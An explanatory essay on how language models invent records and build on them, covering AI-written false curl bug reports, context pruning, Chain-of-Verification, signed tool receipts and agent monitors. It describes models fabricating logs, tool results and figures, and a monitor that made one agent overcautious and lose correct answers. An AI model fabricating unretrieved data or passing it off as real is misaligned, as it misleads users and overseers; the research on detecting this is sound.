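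The curl project has left a much better record. Its volunteers and staff maintain curl, a widely used program that transfers data over the internet. From 2019 the project paid rewards for reports of security flaws. *curl bug-bounty stats* (2024), a post by project leader Daniel Stenberg, counts 477 reports up to October 2024, of which 73 (15.4 per cent) were real vulnerabilities.

By then, false reports with AI-written detail had begun to arrive. Stenberg describes two in *The I in LLM stands for intelligence*. He could dismiss one quickly because its author mentioned having used Bard, Google's chatbot at the time. The other, from December 2023, claimed a memory error in curl's code for WebSocket, a way of keeping a web connection open. It was better written and took more work to reject. He concluded that the problem gets worse as people use the tools more skilfully.

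BugBoard's *HTTP/3 Stream Dependency Cycle Exploit* reproduces the text of a later report about HTTP/3, a version of the web's main protocol. The report contains debugger commands, an analysis of a program crash with an overwritten return address, the name of the function where the crash supposedly happened, and a rule for detecting the attack on a network. These parts support one another, as they would in a genuine report, but Stenberg put the report on his public list of "AI slop", his term for low-quality AI-generated reports.

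In *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), Stenberg estimates that about 20 per cent of the submissions in 2025 were AI slop and that only about 5 per cent had proved genuine by early July. Each report took up the time of three or four people for half an hour to three hours each, or 1.5 to 12 hours of work in total. Eight reports had arrived in the previous week. Much of the remaining 75 per cent was also poor, and Stenberg often suspected AI but couldn't tell, so the fall in the share of genuine reports from 15 to 5 per cent may not all be due to fabrication.

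The reports rarely persuaded the maintainers, who know the code and could check the claims against it, though this took effort. But many of the people who sent the reports seemed to Stenberg to believe they were helping. They had read a detailed account of a flaw and couldn't judge it, so they passed it on. The public record doesn't show how many of these accounts grew over several turns rather than coming from a single request, so the case is better evidence about convincing detail than about snowballing.

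Stenberg tried several ways to stop the reports. According to LWN, a Linux news site that covered a talk he gave in early 2026, he added a form that asked reporters whether they had used AI. This worked for three or four reports, until people stopped admitting they had. Banned users could open new accounts, and public shaming helped only somewhat. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026), he announced that the rewards would stop on 31 January.

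In April 2026, Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that slop was no longer a problem. The share of reports that were confirmed as vulnerabilities had returned to 15 or 16 per cent, although almost every reporter now used AI. *curl up 2026 summary* (May 2026) describes reports arriving at four to five times the 2024 rate, with higher quality than ever. The end of the rewards may have removed the incentive to send in guesses, but the project also changed its reporting platform twice and AI tools improved over the same months, and Stenberg's figures can't separate these causes.

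He also notices that different people now send very detailed duplicates of the same report, which he takes as a sign that AI wrote them. Two strangers who described the same flaw in the same detail would once have counted as independent witnesses in Lewis's sense. If both used the same model, they may be closer to one witness. The maintainers can still check whether the flaw is real by running the code, which an outsider reading about a company's private server can't do.

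## What interrupts the process, and who should be responsible for it

The curl maintainers can test a reported flaw by running the code, but someone reading a chatbot's account of an unfamiliar server usually has nothing to run. Something else has to stop the invention from growing. The user or the chat software can change what the model rereads, and the application can keep its own record of what the model looked up. When an agent works alone, an automatic check can compare its claims with what its tools returned. Developers can also train models to invent less in the first place.

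### Giving the model less of its own text

Later inventions depend on earlier answers, so the software could leave those answers out of the conversation history. In the filler experiment, the carried-over errors disappeared along with the answers that contained them. But leaving answers out could make ordinary conversations worse, and Huang and colleagues measured how much worse.

They took 350 real conversations and had four models, from Qwen3-4B to GPT-5.2, answer the users' later messages with the full history and with shortened versions of it. GPT-5 compared the answers in pairs. The table counts the models that did at least as well with the shortened history, allowing for chance, or did worse by only a small margin:

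| What the model saw besides the new message | Quality of answer | Staying on topic |
|---|---|---|
| User messages and a one-sentence summary of each answer | 3 of 4 models | 4 of 4 |
| The previous exchange only | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| User messages without any answers | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Nothing | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

Summaries often worked better than the full history. In one programming conversation, a model that saw the full history reused code from its first answer and never wrote the function the user wanted. When it saw a one-sentence summary of that answer instead, it wrote the function. Removing the model's earlier answers altogether did the most harm to its replies to follow-up messages such as "Reflect on your response", which make no sense without those answers. About 36 per cent of later messages were new requests, and removing the answers made little difference to the replies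 to those.

Huang and colleagues also built a filter that decides at each turn whether to keep the earlier answers. It computes

$$S = P - \lambda L,$$

where $P$ is the estimated probability that GPT-5 would prefer the answer written with the full history, $L$ is the length of the earlier answers relative to the average, and $\lambda$ sets how much length counts against them. The filter keeps the answers if $S$ reaches a chosen threshold. At one setting, it retained over 99 per cent of the full history's performance for 87 per cent of the tokens.

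The filter saves money, but it could easily fail to stop an invented record. If the user asks "Which accounts appear in that log?", the model can't answer without its earlier text. A filter trained to predict answer quality is therefore likely to keep the invented log exactly when the user asks for more of it.

Summaries carry a similar danger. The researchers told each model to summarise an answer in exactly one sentence, but didn't ask it to say where the contents came from. A page of invented log lines, introduced as hypothetical, might become "The assistant found failed logins on fra-pay-db-03." This summary drops most of the details that a later answer could copy, but it keeps the server and the supposed finding, and omits the warning that they were hypothetical. Nobody has measured how often this happens. A summary limited to what the user said and what tools returned would be safer,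 though it might lose some of the quality that ordinary summaries preserve.

Users can also carry errors into a new conversation themselves. In one of the conversations that Huang and colleagues reproduce, GPT-4 was supposed to keep ten individuals in a simulated population, but its repairs left two, then eight, then two again. The user gave up and asked it to write a passage, including the code, to paste into a new conversation. The new conversation would have started with the faulty code, marked as the user's own words.

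### Asking again without the draft

A fresh session is more useful if it is given the question without the earlier answer. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023) turned this into a procedure in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*. The model drafts an answer, writes questions that would test the draft's claims, answers those questions, and revises the draft where the new answers conflict with it.

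They tested the procedure with Llama 65B, an early open model from Meta, on 56 requests such as "Who are some politicians who were born in Boston?" The results show how much it matters whether the model can see its draft while it answers the test questions:

| Method | Correct names per answer | Wrong names per answer | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft only | 0.59 | 2.95 | 17% |
| Test questions answered with the draft in view | 0.41 | 0.98 | 29% |
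| Draft hidden, questions answered together | 0.38 | 0.68 | 36% |
| Draft hidden, questions answered separately | 0.38 | 0.79 | 32% |

Most of the improvement came from asking the test questions. Hiding the draft reduced the number of wrong names further, as the consistency view predicts. But the method also lost about a third of the correct names, and answering each question separately takes many more calls to the model.

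The procedure works when the model knows the answer but failed to use it in the draft. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that without outside data, the procedure may confirm wrong answers. If the model invented a company's private server, it can at best reply in a fresh session that it has no record of the server. It should give the same reply about a real private server, so the reply doesn't show whether the server exists.

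A newer test suggests that a fresh session helps less than its advocates hoped. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, planted 150 errors in 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts, and had Claude Opus 4.6 review them. In a fresh session, Claude found 27.1 per cent of the errors, and 31.5 per cent of the problems it reported matched a planted error. It did about as well with a single review in the original session (28.3 and 26.2 per cent), and worse with a second review there (22.7 and 21.0 per cent). On a score that combines the two figures, the fresh session was significantly better than the second review, but not significantly better than the single review.

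Song had at first reported a clear advantage over the single review too. When he re-examined the records, he found that 92 per cent of the problem descriptions from one set of same-session reviews appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files. Without saved copies of the model's raw output, he could not confirm that the model had generated them. He dropped that set, and the advantage was no longer significant.

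Slack, the workplace messaging company, gives similar advice to users of its assistant, Slackbot. On its help page, it suggests repeating a question in a new chat if the answer seems doubtful, and starting a new conversation after several messages so that earlier replies don't confuse the assistant. It also warns that if Slackbot has answered "I don't know", asking it to try again without new instructions is likely to produce a hallucination. Getting the same answer in two chats is evidence that it's correct only to the extent that the chats are independent.

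### A record the model cannot write

After the AI Fiesta case, Arjun concluded that "Provenance must belong to the platform." He wants the application to attach to each document it retrieves a source identifier, the retrieval time, the authorisation used and a record of the tool that ran, none of which the model can write. He also wants the application to put a lasting label on any result a model simulates, and to keep account memory, developer instructions and tool results separate so the model doesn't have to work out which is which.

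*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) describes how a harness could make such a record hard to fake. Each time the harness runs a tool, it writes a receipt with an identifier, the tool's name, the time, and hashes of the request $x$ and the result $y$. A hash $h$ is a short fingerprint that changes if the text changes. The harness then computes the signature

$$\sigma = \mathrm{HMAC}_K\big(\text{id},\ \text{tool},\ h(x),\ h(y),\ \text{time}\big),$$

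where HMAC is a standard method for producing a code that nobody can compute without the secret key $K$. The harness never gives the model the key. A model can still write something that looks like a receipt, but its signature will be wrong.

Suppose a user asks for the failed logins on "fra-pay-db-03", a server that doesn't exist. The model writes twelve log lines and adds that it retrieved them at 09:14. The harness has no record of a search, so the application labels the lines "generated text, no look-up". The user then asks which accounts were involved, and the model takes three names from the log it invented. There is still no record of a search, so the application gives this answer the same label. If the user exports an incident report, the report includes the labels.

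If the model does request a search and the tool finds no such server, the receipt records that too. *Epistemic Guard* (2026) proposes separate entries for requests the software rejected before running them and for tools that ran and failed. A user could then tell whether a search found nothing or never ran. In the AI Fiesta case, the values a model listed as "REAL" would have appeared without receipts, and Arjun wouldn't have had to ask for complete files to test the claim.

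The application could also pass the label back to the model with the rest of the transcript. This might discourage further inventions, but nobody has tested it, and in Arjun's session the record kept growing even after the model used the word "hypothetical".

### What a receipt leaves unsolved

An answer often mixes material from several sources. If the model looks up one real hostname and invents the log lines around it, a receipt for the look-up could make the whole answer seem genuine. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Actions with Receipts* that a valid citation and a valid log can still be attached to the wrong claim. Their scheme ties each claim to the exact passage it cites, the version of the source, and the steps that led to the answer.

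A program can check that a claim links to a real passage, but not whether the passage supports the claim. If a real log contains one failed login at 03:12 and the model describes it as a sustained attack, with a correct link to the line, the link passes the check even though the description is wrong. A person or another model has to read the line and judge the description, and the model used as a judge in HalluHard agreed with people on only 88 per cent of such decisions.

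Saving an invention can also give it genuine metadata. If an employee saves an invented incident report to the company's file store, a later search will retrieve it with a correct identifier, time and signature. To prevent the report from being mistaken for a real one, the application would have to keep the "generated" label on the saved file as well.

Arjun notes the opposite risk, that teams used to realistic but synthetic output may dismiss sensitive data that a model really did retrieve.

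### What products already do

According to *Beyond Training* (2026), two of four large vendors sign some of what their models generate. Anthropic signs Claude's reasoning blocks, and Google signs Gemini's reasoning and tool requests. Gemini 3 Pro rejects a programmer's next message if a required signature is missing. These signatures let the company confirm that its model generated a block and that nobody changed it. Outsiders can't use them to verify where a claim came from, and a signed block can still contain an invention.

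The Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting models to tools, doesn't fill the gap. *Epistemic Guard* explains that the protocol standardises how requests and results are sent, but doesn't address whether the model then reports them truthfully.

Slack catches a narrow class of Slackbot's inventions. If an answer links to a file or message that doesn't exist, or names a nonexistent channel or person, the application replaces the reference with a tag such as "Link not found". Slack can do this because it has the complete list of channels and users.

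*Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents* (Iyer, 2026) applies the same idea to tool requests. A short program rejects any request for a tool that isn't on the application's list, or with arguments the tool doesn't accept. Given prompts designed to cause errors, ten models requested nonexistent tools 34 times when they wrote requests as ordinary text, but only 3 times when the provider's interface enforced the correct format. Model size made little difference, and a model with 675 billion parameters did about as badly as ones with 7 or 8 billion. The program rejected all the requests for nonexistent tools, which its design guarantees.

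Both checks depend on a complete list. An application could catch an invented hostname the same way if it had the customer's server inventory. Most general chat services don't have such a list, so labeling everything that didn't come from a look-up is more realistic for them.

### Checks while an agent works

An agent may take dozens of steps before a person reads anything, so its errors have more time to spread. Kaynar and colleagues built a monitor that combines ordinary programs with a second model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is stronger than the agents it supervises. Once a tool error has appeared, Sonnet reviews each step and can send the agent advice. When the agent submits its final answer, the programs check that the answer's main values appear in the tools' output and recompute simple totals. Sonnet then checks whether the answer addresses the task. If the answer fails, the agent gets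 one chance to revise it.

Across the runs with a planted fault, the monitor raised correct answers from 45.6 to 56.3 per cent and cut fabrication from 17.3 to 10.8 per cent. It needed an average of 6.4 extra model calls per run, in runs where the agents took about 11 steps. It also made one agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, too cautious. That agent fabricated 6.9 percentage points less often, but its share of correct answers fell by 5.7 points.

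The researchers' instruction never to invent a value, a much simpler measure, alone cut overall fabrication to 13.7 per cent, which was over half of the reduction achieved with the monitor. But it barely affected correct answers, so the monitor's main advantage is that it helps agents finish the task.

The programs matter because a model judges fabrication poorly without evidence to check against. An early version of the monitor only asked a model whether the answer was fabricated. Of its 118 rejections, 46 were of wrong answers and 39 of correct ones. Searching the tools' output also prevents repetition in a long conversation from counting as evidence. If "fra-pay-db-03" appears in ten earlier answers but in no tool result, the search still finds no support for it.

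But the search rejects an answer only if none of its main values appears in any tool's output. An answer with one retrieved hostname and a dozen invented log entries would pass. Partial data also gets through, because the monitor starts reviewing steps only after an error. In 224 of 324 runs with partial data, the monitor never intervened, and the fabrication rate fell only from 38.3 to 32.1 per cent.

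*The Hallucination Snowball* argues for checking earlier. Prabhjot Singh and Bhushan Pawar published it at a workshop on failures of AI agents at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. They altered figures extracted from company accounts, then had an analyst agent, a writer agent and a reviewer agent work on the result in turn. The reviewer could not see the accounts.

GPT-4o's detection rate fell from 72.0 to 50.9 per cent, and more than half of that fall came at the analyst's stage. A program that compared the text with the correct figures found 91.9 per cent of the errors in the extracted data, then 73.1, 65.0 and 67.1 per cent after the three later agents. Errors therefore became harder to detect mainly when agents turned figures into calculations and calculations into prose. The reviewer made little difference, though the program did slightly better after it. GPT-4o and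 the program both missed the same 23.7 per cent of the errors in the final report.

In a further experiment, 60.7 per cent of the false figures survived without any check, 58.4 per cent with a check at the end, and 16.2 per cent with a check after each agent. The paper concludes that the timing of verification matters more than whether it happens at all. The design made this result almost inevitable, because the final check could flag errors but no later step could correct them. A fairer comparison would send the flagged report back for revision.

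The checks between agents also relied on unusually good information, since they compared each figure with the right answer from the test set. In about a third of the cases they caught, the false figure disappeared but the next agent didn't supply the right one, which left a gap in the report. With the checks, the reports' score for internal consistency fell from 4.44 to 3.93 out of 5. This is a minor drawback, because a consistent report built on a false figure would score well on that measure.

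### Stopping at the first invention

Both agent studies place the check between the model and its next step. Training could prevent the invention in the first place. If a model answers that it has no record of a server, there is no invented hostname for later answers to build on or summaries to preserve, and nobody has to label a log. Training also helps people whose chat service has no tools, receipts or monitor.

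Invented descriptions of missing images fell from 87 to 9 per cent in OpenAI's tests, which suggests that such training can have a large effect. The monitor's reduction was much smaller, though on different tasks. OpenAI's tests also resembled its training tasks, and the improvement didn't fully last. Training models to confess their lapses might catch some of the remaining inventions, but only after the model has written them.

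Training a model to hold back can also make it give fewer correct answers, as OpenAI's SimpleQA results suggest. A developer who sells the model to novelists and to security teams may want different settings for each. Caution alone does not enable a model to detect that a tool has returned only half of a table without warning.

### How to divide the work

Responsibility depends partly on who has the information. Only the harness can detect whether a tool ran, so the application builder has to keep that record. AI Fiesta can't retrain the models it resells, but its software passes them every message, so it could log what each one received. Only the model's developer can change how readily the model invents a name when there is nothing to look up.

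The harder question is where further effort would do most good. In the earlier example with invented numbers, a model had a 10 per cent chance of making a first invention and a 95 per cent chance of building on it at each of four later turns, which gave an 8 per cent chance of a five-answer record. Training that halves the rate of first inventions would bring this down to 4 per cent. Suppose instead that the application catches half of all invented answers, and that catching one ends the record. If each answer gives it a new and independent chance, the probability is

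$$(0.1 \times 0.5) \times (0.95 \times 0.5)^4 \approx 0.0025,$$

or a quarter of 1 per cent. But if the check always misses the same kind of invention, a record that gets past it once will get past it every time. The probability is then half of 8 per cent, no better than with the training.

The pipeline study suggests that errors missed by one check tend to be missed by later ones too. The check after the first agent caught 75.4 per cent of the false figures, and all three checks together caught 76.9 per cent. *The Hallucination Snowball* multiplies the three miss rates as if they were independent, which implies that 10.6 per cent of errors would get past every check, but 23.1 per cent did. Adding more checks of the same kind would therefore catch few more errors, and reducing the number of initial inventions would help more than that calculation implies.

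The figures from Kaynar and colleagues give reasons to change both the application and the model. The researchers emphasise that the type of tool fault explained 1.6 times as much of the variation in fabrication as the choice of model did, which points to the application. But the type of fault explained only about 6 per cent of the variation, and the choice of model about 4 per cent. DeepSeek-V4 without a monitor fabricated in 5.5 per cent of runs, about half the average rate of the four agents with a monitor, so switching models could achieve more than adding the monitor. On partial data, even DeepSeek fabricated in 27.2 per cent of runs. In that case, a tool that reported how many rows it had left out would probably help more than switching models or adding a monitor.

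To compare training with checks directly, researchers could run the same long conversations with two versions of a model, one trained to stop when it lacks a source, and test each version with and without receipts and checks. They would count first inventions, later inventions that build on them, and correct answers lost through caution, and record which inventions got past both the training and the checks. Using both makes sense if they miss different inventions, but if they miss the same ones, whichever takes fewer resources will do nearly as well as the combination.

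Researchers could use logs from real services to find where false records start. In Gurram's experiment, the harness had dropped a request in nearly all of the commercial models' runs without a tool call, a fault that an application builder can fix in an afternoon. If most real cases are like that, fixing the application should come first, but model developers have more to do if most cases begin in plain chats where no tool was available.

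Nobody has tested whether labels change what people believe. An experimenter could show security engineers real and invented logs, with and without labels showing whether a look-up took place, and ask which they would escalate. To be useful, the labels would have to make engineers more doubtful of the invented logs without leading them to ignore the real ones.
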